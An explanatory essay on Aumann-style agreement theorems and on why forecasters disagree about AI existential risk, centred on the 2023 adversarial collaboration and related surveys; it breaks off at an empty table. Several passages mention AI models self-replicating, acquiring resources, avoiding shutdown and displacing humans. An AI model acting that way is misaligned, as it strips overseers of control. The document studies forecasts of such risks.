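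They build the conversation backwards, starting from a set-up that produces every announcement after the first. They then add extra states to each of the first speaker's groups, some in which the claim is true and some in which it is false, until every group gives the credence they want her to announce, so her first announcement reveals nothing. The listener's own signal already excludes the extra states, and his reply makes that public, so the rest of the conversation proceeds as before. In one of their examples, two people agree on 1/4 for four announcements in a row and then both jump to 3/4.

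The theorem lets you choose any prior and signals that would explain a transcript of two people's credences, so you can't show from the transcript alone that they are irrational. But with a given prior, a long disagreement may be very unlikely.

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) proves that two people need at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ announcements for their probabilities to come within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$, however much each of them knows. Aaronson had suspected that real people fail to agree because the conversation would take too long, but he found the opposite. At most 64 announcements are needed to agree within 0.25 with probability 3/4, and at most 1,000 to agree within 0.1 with probability 0.9.

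His proof uses the fact that a well-calibrated person's credences spread further from the default as she learns more. Let $a$ be the credence that Ann has just announced and $b$ Ben's credence after hearing it. Ben now has the information in Ann's number as well as his own, and it follows that

$$E[b^2] - E[a^2] = E[(b-a)^2]$$

where $E$ is the average over everything that might have happened, weighted by the prior. As long as their credences differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, the right-hand side is more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$, so each announcement raises the average squared credence by at least that much. But a squared credence can't be more than 1, so there is room for at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ such increases.

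The announcements don't have to be precise. Aaronson gets a limit of the same form, with a much larger constant, if each person says only whether their credence is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with that of an imagined listener who has heard the whole conversation but has no private signals. The calculations are a bigger problem. He shows that people with limited computing power could imitate the process, but his procedure takes time exponential in $1/\varepsilon^6$, which is a million when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and he accepts that this is not practical.

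Aaronson also describes how these conversations differ from ordinary arguments. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice then says 90%. If the theorem's assumptions hold, she should expect Bob's next credence to be 90% on average, whereas most people in her position would hope for 10% or 15%. Bob will have taken into account everything he can infer from her number, along with his own evidence, so his next credence will be better informed than hers. If she expected it to average less than 90%, she should already have lowered her own.

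### Agreement without the answer

Ann and Ben can also agree on a probability that is much less accurate than the one their combined information would support. Suppose, as in Neyman and Roughgarden's example, that Ann sees one fair coin, Ben sees another, and the claim is that the coins match. Whatever Ann sees, Ben's coin is equally likely to match it, so she says 1/2, and Ben says 1/2 for the same reason. Neither learns anything from the other, because each would have said 1/2 whichever side they saw. They can repeat this forever, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw.

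No rule for combining credences can help them, because both report 1/2 whether or not the coins match. Each coin alone has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim, but the two together show whether it is true. This can't happen with conditionally independent signals, because their likelihood ratios multiply, so two ratios of 1 would give a combined ratio of 1.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis regard such cases as rare. They prove that if you choose the prior at random, with probability 1 a single round of announcements leads to the credence both people would have reached by pooling their evidence. For example, if both coins land heads 51% of the time, Ann says 0.51 when she sees heads and 0.49 when she sees tails, so Ben knows which she saw. A LessWrong review of their paper, which shares the paper's title, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, makes the same point with two slightly unfair dice. The result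 is less reassuring for real people, because they would round both of Ann's numbers to 0.5.

The review also describes a case in which two people start out agreeing and should both become more confident after sharing their credences. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, chosen independently at random. Each knows which toss they saw, but not which the other saw. Both saw heads, so both have a credence of 0.9 that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces this, Benjamin moves to about 0.94, and she does the same after he announces his new credence. If they had told each other which toss they saw, they would have stayed at 0.9 if it was the same one, or moved to 0.99 if it wasn't. They can't find out whether they saw the same toss by exchanging more credences,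 only by discussing the evidence itself.

### Substitutes and complements

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, asked when two people who agree can be sure they have reached the credence they would get by pooling all their information. The answer depends on whether their signals are substitutes or complements. Signals are substitutes if learning one is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if it is worth more. Here, a signal's worth is how much it lowers the expected squared error of a forecast.

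The readings from the two thermometers that are each right 80% of the time are substitutes. The first reading lowers the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, and the second lowers it only to about 0.12. The two coins are complements. Seeing one coin alone doesn't improve your forecast, but seeing both lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.

Frongillo and colleagues assume for their guarantee that the signals remain substitutes at every stage a conversation could reach, a condition they call rectangle substitutes. It isn't enough for the signals to be substitutes at the start. Suppose Ann and Ben both see one coin, and each also sees a private coin. A prize is worth \$20 if the shared coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, plus \$10 if the private coins match. Before they talk, Ann's information is worth more to a stranger than to Ben, because Ben has already seen the shared coin.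 After one announcement each, the result of the shared coin is common knowledge, and the private coins are the only information left to share. Ann and Ben now both expect \$25 if the shared coin landed heads or \$5 if it landed tails, and they are always wrong by \$5.

If the condition holds, two people who reach agreement also reach an accurate estimate, even if they shared very little on the way. With rectangle substitutes, people who are close to agreement also remain fairly close, whereas Aaronson had noted that two people can in general nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply at the next step. If the signals only approximately meet the condition, the guaranteed accuracy falls in proportion.

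The guarantee is numerically weak. For a quantity between 0 and 1, it ensures a typical error below 0.1 only if the two forecasts typically differ by less than 0.0001, though real cases may be much better than this worst case. An "accurate" forecast here is one close to what the pooled signals support, which can still be far from the truth.

Squared error may also be the wrong measure of agreement for rare events. If Alice gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 10 billion and Bob gives it 1 in 100, the squared difference is tiny, although they clearly disagree. Frongillo and colleagues therefore extend their results to other measures, including one based on logarithms under which this gap is large.

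Later work suggests that their condition is quite restrictive. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies people who must choose an action together and tell each other which action they think is best, instead of announcing credences. It shows that the condition holds only in problems that people could solve with a fixed amount of communication. In problems that need more, the benefit agreement can guarantee shrinks exponentially with the number of bits required.

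### What lasting disagreement shows

If the assumptions behind these theorems hold, two people can't go on disagreeing once their credences are common knowledge. A lasting disagreement therefore means at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't show which.

Aumann considered whether his theorem might refute Harsanyi's case for a common prior, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. He thought such disagreement could be evidence against Harsanyi, though not conclusive, because people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic biases. Without a common prior, the last step of Aumann's proof fails, because the probability of the claim given $K$ can differ between people. The local and the visitor at the beach lacked a common prior when they remained at 0.99 and 0.95 after using all the same evidence.

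Aaronson points out that several everyday explanations for disagreement are about priors. Two people may read an ambiguous claim differently, for example, or weigh the same evidence by different standards, but people with a common prior would start with the same credences about what the claim means and how much the evidence should count. He also finds it hard to say what could justify different priors. If the priors come from different schools or friends, the two people could go back to what they believed before those influences and treat everything since as evidence. If the priors come from genes, each has to ask why they should trust an opinion they would not have had with different genes. This is a good reason for people to doubt their own priors, but it doesn't show that they share one.

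The theorems also require both people to be honest and to trust each other to reason correctly. A small loss of trust can keep their probabilities apart. In the nine-card example, suppose Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that Ann never draws conclusions from what other people say. Such a person would have repeated 1/3 even if the card were the 4. Ann's second 1/3 therefore only halves the weight Ben gives to the 4, and he moves to 3/7 instead of 1/3. Her later announcements add nothing, since she would repeat 1/3 in every case he still considers possible. Their probabilities stay at 1/3 and 3/7 permanently, although both are honest, share a prior and reason correctly.

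Ben's doubt would be reasonable about many real people. In separate work on how people misprocess information, Geanakoplos says common failings include taking signals at face value, as when someone knows the price of goods but doesn't ask what must have happened to produce it. Another is failing to notice when nothing happens. In the card example, Ben could reach the right answer only because he noticed that Ann's credence had stayed the same.

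Finally, each person has to know how the other gets information, and this has to be common knowledge too. Aumann argued that this assumption doesn't restrict the theorem, because you can include each person's way of getting information in the description of every state. If Ben isn't sure whether Ann talked to the contractor, you can split each state into one where she did and one where she didn't. But the two people then need a common prior over this much larger set of states, and must both know that they have it. Aaronson also asks how a brain could represent all the possible states of another brain of the same size. He doesn't answer this, but suggests that only a small part of what each person knows will matter for any one topic. The dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* examines a related requirement of the theorem, that everything true in all states of the model is common knowledge.

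Aaronson concludes that since long conversations are not the obstacle, attention should return to where different priors come from. This seems too quick for most actual disagreements. People who argue for weeks without converging, as happened in a 2023 project on AI risk, rarely exchange dozens of carefully revised credences, and hardly anyone can work out what the other must have seen to arrive at a given number. The LessWrong review similarly observes that two people who start at 10% and 90% and bargain their way to the middle are not doing what the theorem describes, because neither uses the other's number to infer hidden evidence. It recommends that people tell each other their evidence and reasoning directly. If two people do this thoroughly and still disagree, different information is no longer a good explanation. The remaining explanations are different priors or a mistake by at least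 one of them.

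## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

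Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters hadn't spent long enough on the arguments for AI risk, and others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It began a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, so its numbers reflect what the participants thought at that time.

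### How the study worked

The institute recruited 22 people in two groups of 11. The sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the institute expected all of them to put the risk above 10%. The institute started its search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

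Every participant forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below a million, or its annual output below \$1 trillion, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might narrow their disagreement. Most other discussion took place on a moderated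 online forum.

### How far the groups moved

| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Averaging their starting medians would have put both groups at about 12.6%, or at 1.8% if they had averaged log-odds. Neither group ended close to either figure. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log-odds.

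Even this movement had little to do with the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought an AI takeover without a catastrophe was more likely, and one gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the sceptics' mean moved slightly away from the concerned group's. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without taking part, so you can't measure how much the discussion contributed.

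Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had worked with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Searching for questions that would change minds

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Nearly all the cruxes they used would be settled by 2030. They chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and developed four questions for forecasts of about an hour.

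For each crux, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their credence in a catastrophe if it did. The researchers calculated the credence if it didn't happen, using the rule that a person's present credence must be the weighted average of the two:

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\neg C)\,P(U \mid \neg C)$$

Here $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is the event. This rule limits the probability a sceptic can give to a large increase in their credence. Someone with a credence of 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to learning something that would raise it to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to learning something that would raise it to 20%.

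Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which is how much its answer would change a person's credence on average. The examples they publish fit this formula:

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C), P(U)\big) + P(\neg C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \neg C), P(U)\big)$$

$$D(x,y) = x\log_{10}\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\log_{10}\frac{1-x}{1-y}$$

A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the credence she gave to whatever happened. $D(x,y)$ is the average improvement in this score from replacing a credence of $y$ with $x$, if $x$ is correct. On a logarithmic scale, a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than one from 15% to 18%. To compare people with very different credences, the researchers also expressed each score as a percentage of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

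In one of their examples, a person has a credence of 20% in a catastrophe and gives a certain event a 35% chance. Her credence would rise to 28% if the event happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The question is worth 0.0045, and certainty about the catastrophe would be worth 0.217, so the question gives her about 2% of the maximum. That was close to the best that any question due by 2030 achieved for the median member of the concerned group. (A question with a later deadline, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070, scored about 9%.)

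For the concerned group, the most valuable question due by 2030 was whether at least three of five leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. It scored 2.4% of the maximum. The sceptics' most valuable question, whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, scored 1.2%. Using each person's own best question instead, the median scores are about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics. Six questions, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, were worth nothing to the median member of either group.

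A second measure, the value of discrimination, estimates how much an answer would narrow the disagreement between two people. The researchers calculated it for each of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, the expected reduction in disagreement was 5.35%.

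That pair were a sceptic with the alias Blake, whose credence in a catastrophe was 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael, whose credence was 22.9%. If METR finds these abilities, Yael will move to 30.5% and Blake will hardly move, so the gap will grow from 22.7 points to about 30. If METR doesn't find them, Yael will drop to 19.4% and the gap will be about 19 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers averaged the log-odds of these two credences to get 22%, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points. (They give 21.5, because they measured the 5.35% reduction on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in percentage points.)

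Even this reduction of about a point depends on whose probability for the finding you use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't expect her credence to rise or fall on average and Blake's barely moves. The gap shrinks on average only if the finding is less likely than Yael thinks, because then she is more likely to end up less worried.

The same effect can widen a disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant with a credence of 30%, gave a 20% chance that the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley would move to 15% if they did and 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic with a credence of 0.0000001%, gave the halving a 1% chance and wouldn't move either way. If Claire is right that the researchers are very unlikely to change their minds, Riley will probably become more worried and the two will be further apart. Of all the questions, this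 one was expected to widen the median pair's disagreement most, by about 10%.

These conditional forecasts are not very reliable. Participants twice estimated what the risk would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. Concerned participants also often said new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, yet several lowered their forecasts during the study because policymakers were paying attention.

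### Longer time horizons

The groups agreed more when the researchers asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, a fall of more than half in the population, and a drop in average self-reported well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
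| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes by 3023, and the sceptics gave 30%. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics.

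They disagreed about what would happen after that. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to deploy such AI widely. They gave this last possibility a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

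The two groups' totals are closer for the broader set of outcomes, but those totals hide differences in severity. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of people by 2100 was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%, so they disagree about more than whether a few people would survive. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything relevant, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

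### Why they still disagreed

The participants may have had little new information to give each other. By the end, each group could list most of the other's main arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that no sceptic's list of the concerned group's best arguments included the claim that many things must go right for humanity to *survive*.

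The forecasts were also predictable, because the institute had chosen people for their opposing views. In Genest and Schervish's formula, you update only on the difference between a person's report and the report you expected. A sceptic who expects the other side to put the risk above 10% learns little when one of them says 25%.

A shortage of new information can explain why the groups barely moved, but not why they started so far apart. If they had started from a common prior, used the same information and trusted each other to reason correctly, they would have had the same credence before the study began. So one of the other explanations is also needed.

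The two groups may have had different priors, which Rosenberg and colleagues favour as part of the explanation. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. If you combine the two medians by dividing out a default credence, the result depends almost entirely on which default you choose. Assuming that the groups' evidence is conditionally independent, credences of 0.1% and 25% combine to 25% if the default is 0.1%, to about 3% if it is 1%, and to 0.1% if it is 25%. The groups can't settle their dispute this way, because they disagree about the default too.

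But the conditional forecasts suggest that their priors about catastrophe were not the only difference. Take a person's odds of catastrophe if some event happens, and divide them by her odds if it doesn't. Her prior odds appear in both numbers and cancel out. Two people who differ only in their prior for catastrophe, and agree on how likely the event is with and without a catastrophe, should therefore get the same ratio. The groups' medians give very different ones:

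| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not | Ratio of odds | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 1% / 0.1% | 10 | 25% / 22.8% | 1.1 |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 1% / 0.02% | 50 | 28% / 16.7% | 1.9 |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0.1% / 0.1% | 1 | 6% / 32.4% | 0.13 |
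| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.1% / 0.1% | 1 | 2% / 23.8% | 0.07 |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 0.2% / 0.12% | 1.7 | 40% / 18.9% | 2.9 |

This is only a rough test. The figures are separate medians, so a ratio may not match any one person's view. For Blake and Yael, the ratios for the METR question are 1.1 and 1.8, much closer together than the groups' ratios. People may also have pictured different events. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine an alarming case of a model avoiding shutdown, while a sceptic imagines one that only technically counts. Still, a ratio of 1 against 0.07 is hard to explain if the groups differ only in their initial credences. They also seem to disagree about what would count as evidence.

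Distrust would explain some of the results in the table. The alignment researchers' opinions were worth the most to the concerned group and nothing to the median sceptic. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about these researchers wouldn't have changed their forecasts at all. One of them, Gus, said of the researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me". Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that neither group trusted the other's reasoning enough to update much on its opinions.

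The question about alignment researchers is a weak test of trust. A researcher who halves her estimate from 20% to 10% is still a hundred times above the median sceptic, so a sceptic could respect her judgment and see no reason to go lower. A better test would have asked how the sceptics would react if the researchers became *more* worried. The question about superforecasters was closer to this, and the concerned group's answers show some trust, since their median estimate was 28% if the superforecasters became more worried and 16.7% if they didn't. Most participants also said they were satisfied with the other group, but they could have been satisfied without trusting its forecasts.

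The groups may also have understood the same arguments but weighed them differently. Many sceptics thought that extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong. If there are five steps and each has a 25% chance given the earlier ones, the risk is about 0.1%. Teshi, a concerned participant, explained that her side asked instead what has to go right for humanity to survive. If three things have to go right and each has a 91% chance given the others, the risk is about 25%. These illustrative numbers show how people can reach the two groups' medians without making an extreme assumption about any single step.

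The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the group had no choice, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that if an argument doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records, it is probably not strong enough.

The sceptics' lack of movement counts against the argument only to the extent that they were more likely to reject it if it was unsound than if it was sound. Suppose superforecasters would reject 30% of sound arguments of this kind and 90% of unsound ones. Their rejection then divides the odds that the argument is sound by 3. If they distrust all long arguments about the future and would reject 90% of both kinds, their rejection provides no evidence. The study didn't measure these rejection rates. A third reader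 suggested checking whether the concerned group also relies on such arguments for other subjects, since relying on them only for AI might be special pleading.

The study's data therefore count against a shortage of information as the whole explanation, and a difference in priors for catastrophe alone also looks unlikely. But the data can't distinguish distrust from different ways of weighing arguments. If Blake thinks Yael gives too much weight to theory, he has a reason to discount her forecasts, and both explanations predict that he will ignore her 22.9%. Participants also saw forecasts and arguments together, so the data don't show how they would have responded to either one alone. And if a "prior" covers everything a person believes before seeing the evidence, including how much each kind of evidence should count, weighing arguments differently is itself a difference in priors.

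### Forecasts that have since resolved

Some of the 2022 tournament's short-range forecasts have proved too cautious. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, reports that a September 2025 follow-up found both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. It also reports that the superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred.

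Faster progress weakens the sceptics' argument that dangerous AI is a long way off. It does much less to weaken their doubts that AI would develop goals that lead to extinction or be able to kill everyone. The concerned group also deserves little credit as forecasters for the faster progress, because experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in 2022 while disagreeing about extinction.

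A resolved question helps to show which group forecasts better only if the groups gave it different probabilities. The METR question is a good test because the median concerned participant gave a positive finding a 25% probability and the median sceptic gave it 1%. A positive finding would favour the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1, while a negative one would favour the sceptics' by only 99 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1. Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a group's success on them should increase trust in its forecast for 2100.

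## What independent signals would require between AI risk camps

Suppose Carol, who is worried about AI, has a credence of 20% that it will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and Sam, a sceptic, has a credence of 1%. Their odds are 1:4 and 1:99. If their private signals are conditionally independent, they can multiply these odds and divide by the odds of their default credence, as the friends planning a day at the beach did.

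| Default credence | Likelihood ratio of Carol's evidence | Likelihood ratio of Sam's evidence | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/4 | 1/99 | 0.25% |
| 10% | 2.25 | 1/11 | 2.2% |
| 1% | 24.75 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 49.75 | about 2 | 33% |

Depending on the default, the same two reports can justify an answer below both credences, between them, equal to Carol's, or above both. If the default is 50%, both have found evidence against a catastrophe, Sam much more than Carol, and the answer is below both credences. If it is 1%, Sam has found no evidence either way and should adopt Carol's credence. If it is 0.5%, even Sam, who calls himself a sceptic, has found evidence for a catastrophe, and the answer is above both.

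A low default makes Carol's 20% harder to dismiss, even though it may sound like a concession to the sceptics. If Sam argues for a default of 0.5% because nothing like this has ever happened, he implies that Carol has evidence that multiplies the odds by 50. He then has to accept a credence of 33%, or explain why her evidence isn't independent of his or why she has misjudged it.

They may also disagree about the default. Suppose Carol thinks the public evidence alone supports 15% and Sam thinks it supports 0.5%. Her private evidence then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, and his has one of about 2. If each accepts the other's evidence, Carol moves from 20% to 33% and Sam from 1% to 1.4%. Both become more worried, but they end up further apart.

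For the combined credence to exceed both reports, their errors must also be almost unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation formula from the forecasting tournaments gives 1.8%, 3.7%, 7.9% and 9.8% for the four defaults, all between the reports of 1% and 20%. With a default of 0.5%, the combined credence is higher than Carol's only if the correlation is below about 0.18. When errors are correlated, Sam's report matters even with a default of 1%, because someone who tends to make the same mistakes as Carol has looked at the question and found nothing.

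### Four conditions

The camps' opinions can be treated as independent signals only if four conditions hold. Arguments and books that both sides have read must count only once, as part of the prior. People's errors in judging this material must be unrelated. No one may have copied their credence from someone already counted. And no one may be counted in a camp because of the conclusion they had already reached.

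Counting the common material only once is hard because almost no one has stated a credence based on it alone. Carol and Sam would have to estimate what they would believe if they knew only the public arguments. As the table shows, raising that estimate from 0.5% to 1% lowers the answer from 33% to 20%.

People's errors are unlikely to be independent if many of them rely on the same assumption. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, covered AI-related catastrophes that would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and at 2% if it progresses slowly. People who learned from the same few writers to expect rapid progress would all overestimate the risk if progress turned out to be slow.

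Agreement within a group can be worthless as evidence if its members were selected for their conclusion, even if each of them reached it independently. Imagine that 10,000 researchers study the arguments for AI risk separately, and that 10% become alarmed if the arguments are sound and 2% if they are unsound. The alarmed researchers then hold a conference. A poll there will show that everyone is alarmed whether or not the arguments are sound, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The useful evidence is the share of the original 10,000 who became alarmed, which the poll can't measure. The same is true of a poll at a conference of sceptics.

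A real poll, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, came close to this. In it, 59 people who were about to attend a meeting on existential security in February 2026 estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, and half answered between 14% and 50%. The organisers warned that people who work on these risks have mostly already decided that the risks deserve attention.

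One critic also pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and recommended memos by prominent members of the same circle before polling them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent. The complaint was mainly about the survey's questions on where to direct resources, so it applies less to the 25% figure, but nobody recorded which memos each attendee had read before answering.

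Selection can also happen when people decide whether to answer a survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in a large survey of AI researchers because he thought its questions took an existential threat for granted. About 20,000 researchers were invited. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,778 took part, about one in seven. With so few replies, a modest difference in willingness to answer matters a lot. If a fifth of researchers were very worried and were three times as likely as the others to reply, they would make up 43% of the respondents.

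### What the camps share

Everyone who has followed the debate has seen much of the same evidence. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration read the concerned side's main essays, and both groups had access to the same benchmark results. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes two conclusions people draw from this public record. Some extrapolate the past decade's growth in AI and reach forecasts that sound like science fiction. Others expect AI to be a "normal technology" whose effects will be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and will come slowly enough for societies to adapt.

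Public incidents are also shared evidence, even when people interpret them in opposite ways. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how soon a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that models had reached a dangerous level, and so expected restrictions soon. Others argued that companies' voluntary restraint replaces government action, which would make restrictions less urgent. Both groups knew about the decision, so neither could treat it as private evidence.

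People in these camps may also have private signals. An engineer may have spent years watching models fail in ways that benchmarks don't capture. An employee of an AI company may have seen unpublished test results. A superforecaster has made hundreds of predictions, checked how they turned out, and learned how often dramatic ones fail. If Carol has worked at an AI lab and Sam has a long forecasting record, each probably knows something the other doesn't.

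Signals like these are hard to share. Babic and colleagues mention an easy case, in which one doctor has clinical evidence about a patient's cancer, another has molecular evidence, and they can tell each other what they found. Sam can't as easily share with Carol his sense of how often dramatic predictions fail. He may not know which of his past forecasts formed it, much as the chicken-sexers couldn't say what they were looking at.

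A signal can be private from the other camp but shared within one's own. If a hundred employees have seen the same alarming test result, Sam should count it as new evidence only once. Few people can have this kind of evidence. Of the 4,260 researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed in 2024, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. They also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. Hands-on experience may therefore make someone's credence less extreme, so the most confident people don't necessarily have the best private evidence.

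### Different evidence or different judgment

If the camps disagree because they have different evidence, they should share it, and both could end up with credences above or below any in the range they now span. If they have the same evidence but judge it differently, they are in the same position as the two meteorologists.

Suppose the evidence on AI, properly weighed, supports a credence in catastrophe of either 25% or 0.5%. Carol is 80% sure that it supports the higher figure, which gives her a credence in catastrophe of 20%. Sam is 2% sure, which gives him 1%. If their judgments are independent and the two figures were equally likely to begin with, their combined odds for the higher figure are 4 × 2/98, or about 0.08. Both should then move to a credence in catastrophe of about 2.3%.

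Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, argues that much of the scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the arguments. He surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew more about it were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated.

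His survey also covered "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents who knew the concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

These results only weakly support the view that the camps have different evidence. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Some people may also have read about the concept because they were already worried about AI. About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field had reached through a single fellowship. They knew the concepts and were much more worried than the rest, so they may account for much of the correlation.

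Field also tested the explanation more directly with an experiment. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news article about AI. If people were sceptical because they hadn't heard the arguments, the warnings should have changed their minds. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This was not a strong test, because the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got far enough to answer the later questions.

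A longer presentation did change some people's minds. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered Kestin's questions and objections for about 35. The 89 people who completed both surveys chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

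| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
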